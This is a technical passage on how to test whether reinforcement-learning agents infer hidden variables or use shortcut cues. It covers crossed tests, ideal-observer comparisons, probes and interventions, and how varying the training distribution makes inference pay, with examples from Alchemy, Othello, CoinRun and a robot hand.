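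The result also depends on which action the tester scores. After an exchange, an agent that chooses its first press by the wall colour and then corrects itself will start the wrong way but still reach the right end. The first press shows that it uses the colour, and the correction shows that it responds to the controls. A tester who recorded only the first press would mistake it for an agent that uses only the colour.

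A test with few episodes can't rule out occasional mistakes. An agent that makes no mistakes in 40 crossed episodes could still have an error rate as high as about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The main weakness of crossed tests is that the tester has to suspect the right cue. For example, the tester would have to overwrite the text on the debugging display, instead of repainting the walls, to expose an agent that reads that text.

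Sometimes the suspected cue is a whole set of statistical patterns. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, tested whether agents rely on such patterns with a game on a grid of 49 tiles. The player sees one red tile at the start and has to find the others while uncovering as few blue tiles as possible. The hidden variable is the shape the red tiles form, which is a chain, a tree or a loop generated by simple rules. A player who works out the shape can use it to find the remaining red tiles, but a player can also do fairly well by learning which tiles tend to be red together.

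Kumar and colleagues therefore made imitation boards with similar statistics but without the rules. They trained a network to predict each tile of the original boards from the other 48. Then they started with boards of random tiles and used the network to redraw them one tile at a time, going over each board 20 times. The two kinds of board did not differ significantly in their balance of red and blue or in how often neighbouring tiles matched.

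People did better on the original boards than on the imitations, whereas recurrent agents did better on the imitations. On the original boards, people's success rate rose in the second half of a game, as one would expect if they had worked out the shape by then, but the agents' success rate fell. Changing the network to favour local patterns made the agents better than people on the imitation boards, but they were still worse than people on the originals.

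This only resembles a crossed test, because Kumar and colleagues trained separate agents on the two kinds of board and never switched an agent from one to the other. The imitation boards might also be easier for a network for some unrelated reason. But some imitations happened to be shapes that the rules could have produced. People did better on these than on the other imitations, while the agents showed no significant difference.

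### Comparison with an ideal observer

An ideal observer is a program that keeps an exact belief state and chooses the best action given that state. It is given the process that generates the situations, but it must infer the hidden variable from the same evidence as the agent. Its score therefore shows how well an agent could do by making full use of the evidence.

Wang, King and colleagues (2021) designed the video game *Alchemy* for this comparison. The player dips stones into potions, which can change a stone's size, colour or shape, and therefore its value. A marker on each stone shows its value (−3, −1, 1 or 15 points), which the player collects by dropping the stone into a cauldron. An episode has ten one-minute trials, each with three new stones and twelve new potions.

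The hidden variable is the "chemistry", which determines the possible stones, their values and what each potion does to them. It changes only between episodes. There are 167,424 possible chemistries, but all obey rules that let a player learn quickly. For example, the red potion does different things in different episodes, but the green potion always does the opposite of red. A player who has seen red make a stone larger knows, without trying it, that green makes stones smaller.

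The ideal observer tracks which chemistries are still possible and searches for the actions that give the highest expected score by the end of the trial. Wang and colleagues compared it with two trained agents, IMPALA and V-MPO, and with two other hand-written players, an oracle and a random heuristic. The oracle knows the chemistry from the start. The random heuristic picks a stone, applies potions at random until the stone is worth 15 points, and moves on to the next.

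| Player | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| IMPALA | 140.2 |
| V-MPO | 156.2 |
| V-MPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Oracle | 288.5 |

V-MPO beat the random heuristic by 10.5 points, less than 8 per cent of the ideal observer's 138.7-point advantage over the same heuristic. The oracle scored only about four points more than the ideal observer, so a good player loses little by having to discover the chemistry. No cue in this game gives the chemistry away, so an agent's failure to infer it shows up in the score. Without the heuristic for comparison, though, V-MPO's 156 points might have looked like evidence of learning.

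A low score could also come from trouble with seeing, moving or planning. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues made a symbolic version of the game, in which the agent receives a list of the stones' and potions' features and chooses a stone and what to do with it. V-MPO did no better in this version, so trouble with seeing and moving could not fully explain its low score.

The ideal observer used fewer potions in the tenth trial than in the first, because by then it had identified their effects. V-MPO used more than the ideal observer in the first trial and did not use fewer by the tenth, even though its random-looking experiments had produced enough evidence for an ideal observer to narrow down the chemistry. A hand-written model with no built-in knowledge that potions came in opposite pairs also fitted the agent's choices better than one with that knowledge.

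Finally, they gave V-MPO the ideal observer's belief state as an extra input in the symbolic game. The agent's score rose sharply, its potion use fell over the episode, and its choices now fitted the model that included the pairs. When given the true chemistry instead, it scored close to the ideal observer. The agent could therefore act well when it was given a belief about the chemistry, but it had not learned to form one itself.

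In the three-dimensional game, the extra input helped less until the agent also received the symbolic description of the stones and potions. The agent apparently also had trouble connecting the chemistry with what it saw.

The network itself could learn the inference. Wang and colleagues also trained the V-MPO agent to report how many stones and potions of each kind were present. In the symbolic game, this brought its score close to the ideal observer's without any extra input during the test.

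Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022), in *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, later got much higher scores in the symbolic game by training a network to predict what would happen next and using its predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. The network trained on a million episodes of random play, while V-MPO had trained on a billion episodes.

| Search steps per move | Average score |
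|---|---|
| 100 | 79.3 |
| 500 | 161.8 |
| 1,250 | 207.1 |
| 2,500 | 220.5 |
| 5,000 | 229.5 |
| 10,000 | 251.5 |

The network has to use the effects of earlier potions in the episode to predict what a potion will do, so it must infer at least part of the chemistry. The same network produced every score in the table, so its predictions were just as good when the agent had only 100 search steps and did much worse than the random heuristic. A low score relative to an ideal observer can therefore come from poor planning instead of poor inference, which is why Wang and colleagues needed further tests.

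### When trained agents match the ideal

In simpler tasks, trained agents can come very close to an ideal observer. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, used ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks whose best policy they could calculate exactly. In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines whose hidden chances of paying out change with every episode. An optimal player has to remember only how often each machine has paid out and how often it has not. After training, recurrent networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal player.

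Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal workings of the network and the ideal player. They treated each as a state machine, which combines its current state with a new input to produce an output and its next state. One machine simulates another if some map φ from the other's states to its own preserves both the outputs and the changes of state. Suppose φ maps the ideal player's record of "three wins, one loss" to a certain pattern of activity in the network. For the network to simulate the ideal player, a win on the next play must move it to the pattern that φ assigns to "four wins, one loss", and it must choose as the ideal player would at each point.

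The researchers trained a small network to find the best map φ in each direction between the trained agents' states and the ideal player's, then measured the remaining errors. In almost all cases, the trained agents' mapped states were close to the ideal player's.

However, the error in the states was often not significantly larger for untrained networks than for trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which even a recurrent network with random weights retains traces of its past inputs, and a flexible map can recover the counts from them. Matching states are therefore weak evidence that an agent infers the hidden variable unless its outputs also match, since an untrained network may hold the right information without acting on it.

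In theory, an agent that fully maximises its reward over a set of such tasks must behave like the ideal observer for that set, though training is not guaranteed to produce such an agent. Mikulik and colleagues' networks learned to behave this way, but the V-MPO agent in Alchemy did not, even after a billion episodes of the symbolic game. The likely reason is that a few running totals are enough for the slot machines, whereas a player in Alchemy has to combine several rules to learn much from each potion.

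An agent that matches an ideal observer perfectly may not be inferring the variable from the effects of its own actions, because an ideal observer also uses any cue that is reliable in the situations it is designed for. If blue walls always go with normal controls, an agent that only reads the wall colour matches the ideal observer exactly. To detect such a shortcut, the tester has to calculate the ideal policy for situations in which the cue and the variable are independent, and test the agent there.

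The calculation is also infeasible for most realistic tasks. Wang and colleagues could do it only because they had designed the whole game, and even their ideal observer planned only to the end of each trial.

### Reading the agent's memory

A probe is a simple model fitted to predict a variable from a network's internal activity, like the classifier that Yamin and colleagues used at the fork. The tester leaves the agent unchanged, records its activity in many episodes, fits the probe to some of them and checks its accuracy on the rest.

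Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, measured the mutual information between an agent's memory and its correct belief state. Mutual information, measured in bits, captures any relation between the two, however complicated. In one of their tasks, a T-shaped maze, a sign at the start shows which arm contains treasure, and the agent has to remember which one until it reaches the fork 50 steps later.

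They trained five kinds of recurrent network and repeated the measurement throughout training. Networks with more information about the belief state tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.82. No network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward, and the best ones reached about 6.5 bits. In three tasks with more uncertainty, such as climbing a mountain with a faulty altimeter, the correlations were between 0.55 and 0.60.

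In the maze, memory could contain at most log₂ 102, or 6.67, bits of information about the belief state, because there are 51 positions and two places for the treasure. Position accounts for log₂ 51, or 5.67, of those bits, and the treasure's location for only one. An agent that tracked its position perfectly but forgot the sign could therefore still have well over 5 bits, although it would choose the wrong arm half the time. Since a high total does not show that memory contains the treasure's location, which the agent needs at the fork, a tester should measure that bit separately.

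In another experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues separated relevant from irrelevant information by adding variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. As training went on, the memory held more information about the relevant part of the state and less about these variables, which suggests that training shapes memory around what the agent needs. But finding a variable in memory does not show that the agent uses it. With four irrelevant variables, the memory still held more bits of information about them than about the whole relevant part of the state, because there was more to know about them.

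A successful probe also does not show how the agent got the information. A probe for the control setting succeeds even on an agent that only reads the wall colour, because activity that represents blue also identifies normal controls.

One remedy is to test the probe in episodes with the colours swapped. The probe will be wrong every time if the agent stores only the colour, but still right if the agent instead stores the result of its last vertical move.

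But a network may store both the colour and the setting, and a probe fitted to episodes in which the two always match can rely on either one. If it takes the shortcut of relying on the colour, it will fail after the exchange even though the agent has inferred the setting. A safer method is to pair colours and settings at random in both the fitting and the testing episodes. The colour then doesn't predict the setting, so the probe can succeed only if the memory contains evidence from the controls.

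Even this probe may pick up information that the agent ignores. A recurrent network could choose every press by the colour and still retain its last few positions and actions, from which a probe could work out the setting. Similarly, the V-MPO agent in Alchemy gathered evidence about the chemistry that it did not act on.

### Changing the agent's memory

To find out whether an agent uses what a probe finds, the tester can alter that part of the agent's activity and see whether its behaviour changes. The situation stays the same, so the alteration must have caused any difference.

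*Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on agents that model other agents, recommends a version of this test called ablation. The tester uses a probe to locate the part of the network that seems to represent the variable, then removes that part. If the agent still succeeds, it was probably using a shortcut or did not need that part, though the network might also have a second copy of the information elsewhere. If the agent fails, the removal may have damaged something other than the variable.

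Replacing the information gives a more exact prediction than removing it. In the corridor, a tester could wait until the agent has tried the controls and returned to the fork, then change its memory to represent the opposite setting. If the agent uses this memory, it should press the other button and walk into the wrong arm. Damage to the network would be unlikely to produce this specific error.

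In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Emergent World Representations* (Li and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello until it could predict which moves would be legal next. Its input never included the board, so the positions of the discs were hidden. A probe could still recover the contents of each square from the network's activity. The researchers then adjusted the activity until the probe indicated a disc of the other colour on one square. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to it.

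Memorised games can't easily explain the last result, since no training game could have contained those boards. The moves also fully determine the board, and the network had no other input to use as a cue.

In the painted corridor, the same method would not distinguish an agent that infers the hidden variable from one that reads the colour. A colour-reading agent has internal activity that represents blue or red and determines which button it presses. If the tester switches that activity from blue to red, the agent presses the other button. Switching the corresponding state in an agent that had tested the controls would have the same effect, so the intervention shows only that each agent uses its internal state.

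A second step can reveal the source. After altering the state, the tester makes the agent take a horizontal step, which provides no evidence about the controls. An agent that remembers the result of a vertical move should keep the altered state, while one that reads the walls at every step should return to its original state when it next sees them. An agent that read the wall colour once and memorised it should also keep the altered state, so the tester would still need a crossed test.

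### What another agent can see

Experiments on whether an agent can take another's point of view show how these tests can leave a question open. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) based its task on studies of chimpanzees in which a low-ranking animal got more food when the dominant one couldn't see some of it.

In the computer version, a subordinate agent moves around a grid that also contains a dominant agent and one item of food. The subordinate earns 1,000 points for eating the food if the dominant can't see the food, and loses 1,000 if the dominant can. It also loses 0.1 points for each step. The dominant and the food appear at random positions within a five-by-five area. The hidden variable is whether the dominant sees the food.

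The most successful agent saw and moved relative to its own position and direction. It took the food in 93 per cent of episodes when this was safe and avoided it in 99 per cent when it was unsafe. For three of the four types of agent, a linear probe could also predict from the agent's internal activity whether the dominant saw the food.

These results fit the idea that the agent works out what the dominant sees. Aru and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, point out that it could instead combine the dominant's position and direction with the position of the food, though they say they are not claiming it did. Labash and colleagues had already acknowledged this possibility and noted that the chimpanzee experiments included obstacles to hide the food.

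Without obstacles, the two explanations cannot come apart. The dominant sees everything in the half of the grid in front of it. Let p be its position, n the direction it faces and f the position of the food. Leaving aside how the simulator treats the boundary, the dominant sees the food exactly when

n · (f − p) ≥ 0

which means that the food is not behind it. An agent that calculates this and an agent that imagines the dominant's view would act alike in every situation the environment can produce. No crossed test is possible there, and a probe for one explanation is also a probe for the other.

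In this environment, position and direction determine what the dominant sees, so it would be misleading to call them a spurious correlate. They are also the agent's only way to find out what the dominant sees, because the dominant's view has no observable effect until the agent eats the food, and then the episode ends. It is still unclear how far the agent's method extends.

Putting a wall between the dominant and the food would help test whether an agent infers what the dominant can see. The formula would still count the food as visible, so an agent that relied on it would stay away, while an agent that worked out the dominant's view would go and eat.

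However, if the training episodes had included such walls, the agent could have learned a longer formula that also checks for walls along the line of sight. A more demanding test would use an agent that had learned from its own camera that walls block its view, but had never encountered a wall that blocked the dominant's view. If it took the food the first time it encountered such a wall, it would have applied its own experience to another agent. If it stayed away, the result would be less clear, because nothing in its training had shown that walls block the dominant's view too.

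Aru and colleagues describe similar disputes about chimpanzees and human infants, and note that adults also use simple rules in these tasks when they are busy with something else. For this reason, they are cautious about crediting artificial agents with such abilities on the basis of simpler tests. Their advice to look inside the network is sensible, but even a successful intervention in the original environment would not show which of the two explanations is correct. To distinguish them, the environment has to include situations where they predict different actions.

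### Three agents in one corridor

Suppose three agents train on the same 100 corridor levels. Each level has its own wall pattern and a fixed control setting, and the designer has painted it blue if the controls are normal and red otherwise. The first agent ignores the walls, tests the controls and remembers the result. The second reads the colour at every step. The third recognises each wall pattern and recalls that level's control setting. All three reach the correct end in every training episode.

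The table gives the results to expect if each agent uses only its own method, stores only what it uses and guesses when it meets an unfamiliar pattern. Real networks may combine these methods. The reward figures again exclude the penalties for walking to the goal and for running out of time.

| Test | Infers the setting | Reads the colour | Memorises the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline: success of a model trained on these levels without its vertical position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
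| Crossed test: success on familiar levels with the controls reversed | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Crossed test: success on new levels with the colour code reversed | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Reward below that of an ideal observer, on the training levels | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward below that of an ideal observer, with walls and controls paired at random | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Probe for the setting: accuracy on the training levels, before any vertical move | 50% | 100% | 100% |
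| Probe for the setting: accuracy after a vertical move, with walls and controls paired at random | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Intervention: presses the other button when the tester reverses the decoded state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intervention: keeps the reversed state after a horizontal step | Yes | No | No |

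## Changing the training distribution so that inference pays

On the 100 corridor levels, the agent that tests the controls earns slightly less reward than the agents that read the colour or recall the level, so more training on those levels would not favour it. To change this, the designer has to add situations in which the shortcut leads to the wrong action for the hidden variable's value, and make them common enough that an agent using the shortcut earns noticeably less reward.

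### Making the shortcut lose

Each shortcut in the corridor needs its own change to the training episodes.

| Shortcut | Change to the training episodes | Shortcut's success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the wall colour | Paint the walls at random | 50% |
| Read the printed setting | Print a random setting | 50% |
| Press the button named in the instruction | Swap the controls in half the episodes | 50% |
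| Recognise the level and recall its setting | Choose the setting afresh each time a level appears | 50% |

An agent that tests the controls succeeds every time under all four changes. The first two randomise a cue, and the third widens the range of hidden values. The fourth treats wall patterns the way renumbering treats the characters in Omniglot, and makes the levels mutually exclusive. Yin and colleagues mention that a designer can also remove from the input whatever identifies the task, which here would mean making all the walls plain.

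The designer can also leave most episodes unchanged and add some counterexamples. If the walls are painted at random in a share q of the episodes, the colour is wrong in q/2 of all episodes. By the earlier calculation, an agent that follows the colour can then gain 0.49q by learning to correct itself, which is about 0.1 when q is 0.2 and 0.001 when q is 0.002. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels made a large difference.

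Exchanging the colours also works, but only if the designer doesn't do it too often. Exchanging them in half the episodes leaves them with no information about the controls, but exchanging them in 90 per cent makes them a good cue again, with their meanings reversed.

Varying a hidden condition during training helps only if the condition affects which action is best. Yamin and colleagues call two hidden conditions control-equivalent if the same actions are near-optimal in both, for every goal and in every state. If some corridors have sticky buttons that occasionally fail, the best button to press is the same as in corridors with reliable buttons, so training on both gives the agent no reason to find out whether its buttons stick.

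### How many levels are enough

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* measured how many distinct levels an agent needs to train on before it generalizes to new ones. Each agent trained for the same number of steps, on either a set of between 100 and 16,000 CoinRun levels or an unlimited supply.

The researchers repeated the experiment with RandomMazes, in which an agent with a recurrent network looks for a goal in a maze up to 25 cells wide. It sees only the nine-by-nine patch around itself. If it recognises a training maze, it can recall the way to the goal, but in a new maze it has to explore and remember where it has been. The table gives the share of levels that agents solved.

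| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | RandomMazes, training levels | RandomMazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| 64,000 | not tested | not tested | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

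The performance gap between training and new levels fell below two percentage points with 4,000 training levels in CoinRun, but only with between 32,000 and 64,000 in the mazes. The games and networks differ in other ways, but the mazes are the better test of inference. In CoinRun, the agent needs to know its own speed, which a single image would not normally show, but it doesn't have to infer it because the designers painted the speed into a corner of the image.

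In a harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered around each level, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 on those levels, while agents trained on 1,600 averaged 10.4 on theirs. The average then rose to 15.2 for agents trained on 409,600 levels, which scored the same on new levels. With enough variety, general skill earned more reward in training than memorising 100 levels did. The researchers think the easier levels in a large set helped the agents learn to play the harder ones.

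Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to 16 games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where an agent had to complete each level to reach the next. These agents got through the first several levels of most games, but when the order was randomized, they showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. They had rarely got past the 20th level in training, so their training set was tiny, however many levels remained in the sequence.

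Even unlimited ordinary CoinRun levels give an agent no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level. Gerigk and colleagues make the same point about robots, that more data reduces shortcut learning only when it introduces the relevant variation.

### Recalling a task or estimating it

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied the effect of variety in a setting where they could calculate the ideal answer. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a number y from a list x of eight numbers. Within a task,

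y = w · x + noise

where w is a hidden list of eight weights. The transformer sees up to 16 examples from one task and predicts y for each x in turn, using the examples before it. Every training sequence uses one of M stored values of w, with fresh x and fresh noise. In the test, w is new.

The researchers compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first knows the M stored tasks and works out which one it is probably facing. Its estimate of w is the average of the stored values wᵢ, each weighted in proportion to

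exp(−Σ(y − wᵢ · x)² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. No predictor does better on the training tasks. The second predictor, ridge regression, ignores the stored tasks and estimates w directly:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X and y contain the examples, and I is the identity matrix. This is the best predictor when w is drawn from a normal distribution, as in the test.

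In one dimension, suppose the stored tasks have slopes of −1 and 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and a new task has a slope of 0.5. After one example, x = 2 and y = 1, the first predictor estimates a slope of almost exactly 1, and more examples will not correct it. Ridge regression estimates 0.47. If the true slope were 1, the example would have y = 2. The first predictor would then be right, and ridge regression would estimate 0.94.

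With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. It used the examples only to infer which stored task they came from. As the number of training tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression, and with enough of them it matched ridge regression on new tasks.

With 16,384 or fewer tasks, training on more sequences from the same tasks made the transformer more like the predictor that recalls tasks, while with 32,768 or more it made the transformer more like ridge regression. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not move the threshold.

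This result suggests that training does not always produce the method with the lowest training error. With any finite number of tasks, recalling them gives a lower training error than ridge regression, yet above the threshold the transformer learned a method that was slightly worse on its training tasks and much better on new ones. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process favours the simpler solution. As the number of tasks grows, the two ideal predictors also become more alike, so recalling tasks has a smaller advantage over ridge regression and requires the network to store more.

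The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the length of w, doubling when w went from 8 to 16 numbers and again when it went from 16 to 32. This is encouraging because the number of tasks needed to cover all possible values of w grows exponentially with its length. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Making the small transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can store more tasks. In Cobbe and colleagues' games, by contrast, larger networks generalised better, but the smaller ones often struggled to learn the games at all.

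It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large collection of text.

### What a robot hand remembered

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) widened the range of hidden values on a much larger scale. They trained a recurrent network in simulation to control a robot hand that turned a block or a Rubik's cube. The simulator varied the object's size and mass, gravity and many other properties between episodes, but the network did not receive their values. Training began with a single set of values, and the ranges widened as the network improved.

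To find out what the network had inferred, the researchers trained a probe to predict from the network's memory whether a property of the object was above or below average. The probe did little better than guessing at the start of an episode, but within a few seconds of handling it was right about the object's size more than 80 per cent of the time, so the information must have come from handling the object. A finer probe, choosing among eight equal ranges of size, ended up about as uncertain as if four of them were equally likely.

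The researchers also probed the block-turning network at four stages of training, each with wider ranges than the last. The table compares the probe's accuracy after 4.8 seconds with how many times in a row, up to 50, the network turned the block to a requested position.

| Range of simulated conditions | Probe accuracy for block size | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
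|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 68% | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 75% | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Large | 79% | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Extra large | 83% | 45.0 | 16.0 |

The later networks had also trained for longer, so the table alone does not show that the wider ranges improved their memory. For performance, a fairer comparison is with a network that trained for about as long as the one in the "Large" row, but with ranges the researchers had set by hand. That network averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and only 2.7 on the real hand.

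Experiments with the Rubik's cube suggest that the network used what it remembered. In simulation, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the network's memory partway through an episode, flips slowed down and then sped up again. When they kept the memory but changed the physical properties, flips also slowed down, and the network failed more often than it did after losing its memory. The network apparently did worse with out-of-date information than with none, as one would expect if it was acting on that information.

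The network did not infer everything that varied. For the mass of the Rubik's cube, which ranged from 36 to 158 grams, the probe was right only 50 to 60 per cent of the time, though it did better on the mass of the block. The researchers suggest the cube's mass matters less because the hand turns the cube slowly but tosses the block.

Randomisation also helped the separate network that located the cube from camera images. Without it, the average error in the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With random lighting, colours and other changes, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

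Starting with wide ranges worked less well. Networks trained from scratch on a fixed range learned more slowly the wider the range was, and the researchers expect that on a hard enough task, such a network would get too little reward to learn from.

### When another shortcut takes over

A designer who removes one cue may leave others that work just as well. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars image dataset to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Each image shows a car that the network has to classify as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background matches the type 95 per cent of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Within each type the two cues vary independently, so both are wrong in only 0.25 per cent of the training images.

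A classifier that ignores the car can be right 95 per cent of the time by following either the background or the object. If the designer balances the backgrounds, so that each type of car appears equally often in town and country, the classifier can still reach 95 per cent by following the object. Balancing the backgrounds therefore doesn't increase the accuracy it would gain by using the car.

Li and colleagues found that many existing remedies reduce reliance on one shortcut but increase reliance on another. They also discovered a shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. When the researchers added a similar watermark to all the test images, ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified a goldfish as a carton, and its overall accuracy fell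 from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent.

One of the networks they tested had trained on images with altered textures, a method meant to stop networks from relying on texture. Adding the watermark raised its accuracy on pictures of cartons by 52 percentage points, compared with 40 for the ordinary ResNet-50, so on this measure it relied more on the watermark. But its overall accuracy fell by less, 17.3 points compared with 26.7 for the ResNet-50, so the evidence from this network is mixed.

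Their own remedy trains on changes to several shortcuts together, so the designer has to know which kinds of shortcut to change. They cite a theoretical result that no method can remove unknown shortcuts without built-in assumptions. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* likewise observes that existing methods assume designers already know the possible shortcuts or can discover them by inspecting the network. It proposes identifying the relevant shortcuts first, then using them to build a more robust model.

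*FORT-Searcher* (2026) shows how a designer might draw up such a list for search agents, which are language models that answer a question by looking up evidence in several steps. Suppose a question describes a novelist by her birthplace, her first job and the subject of her second book. The agent is supposed to gather evidence on each clue and find the person who fits them all. The paper lists four ways around this:

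- One clue may be so specific that it identifies the answer alone.
- A single web page may confirm several clues at once.
- The question may contain a name or quotation that lets the agent skip a step by searching for it directly.
- The model may already know the answer from its earlier training.

The remedies include vaguer clues, facts from several sources and questions about obscure subjects. An exact quotation can make a clue too specific and its subject too easy to recognize, so fixing one problem at a time may not be enough.

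Training an agent under a wide range of conditions can sometimes prepare it for changes that nobody planned for. The robot hand that Akkaya and colleagues trained could still turn the Rubik's cube while wearing a rubber glove or with some of its fingers tied together, although it had not trained under either condition. They did not measure how well it did under these conditions.

### When caution is the best policy

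Randomising a hidden variable doesn't reward inference if one way of acting works well enough for all its values. A robot hand, for example, doesn't need to infer a cube's mass if it can turn the cube slowly enough that the mass doesn't matter. In the corridor, no single way of acting works for both settings, because they require opposite buttons.

A cautious policy of this kind is optimal when finding out the hidden value would cost more than knowing it is worth. Let R(a, z) be the reward for acting in way a when the hidden value is z. Knowing z in advance is worth

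V = E[maxₐ R(a, z)] − maxₐ E[R(a, z)]

on average, where E is the average over the training distribution. The first term is the reward for choosing the best action for each value, and the second is the reward for the best single action. If V is smaller than the cost of the cheapest useful test, the agent should not investigate. If evidence arrives free, caution is optimal only when no evidence the agent could receive would change its best action.

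For example, a walking robot might cross floors that are either dry or icy but look the same. Walking fast earns a reward of 10 on a dry floor and −30 on ice, where the robot falls. Walking slowly earns 6 on both. Testing the floor with one foot subtracts 1 from the reward and reveals whether the floor is dry or icy.

| Share of icy floors | Always fast | Always slow | Test, then choose | Best policy |
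|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.2 | 6 | 8.92 | Always fast |
| 10% | 6 | 6 | 8.6 | Test |
| 50% | −10 | 6 | 7 | Test |
| 90% | −26 | 6 | 5.4 | Always slow |

Adding a few icy floors makes testing worthwhile, but adding too many makes it pointless again, because walking slowly is then nearly always right. A designer who fills the training set with difficult conditions for safety may therefore get a robot that treats every floor as icy. Even when half the floors are icy, testing earns only one point more than always walking slowly, and the robot gains nothing until it has learned both to test the floor and to act on the result.

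The cautious robot does not rely on a cue, so a crossed test has nothing to reverse. Comparing it with a robot that has no memory is more informative, because the memoryless robot can walk slowly just as well.

Longer episodes can make inference worthwhile without changing the proportion of icy floors. If 90 per cent of floors are icy and the robot tests once before crossing the same floor three times, it earns an average of 18.2, compared with 18 for always walking slowly. With ten crossings, the averages are 63 and 60.
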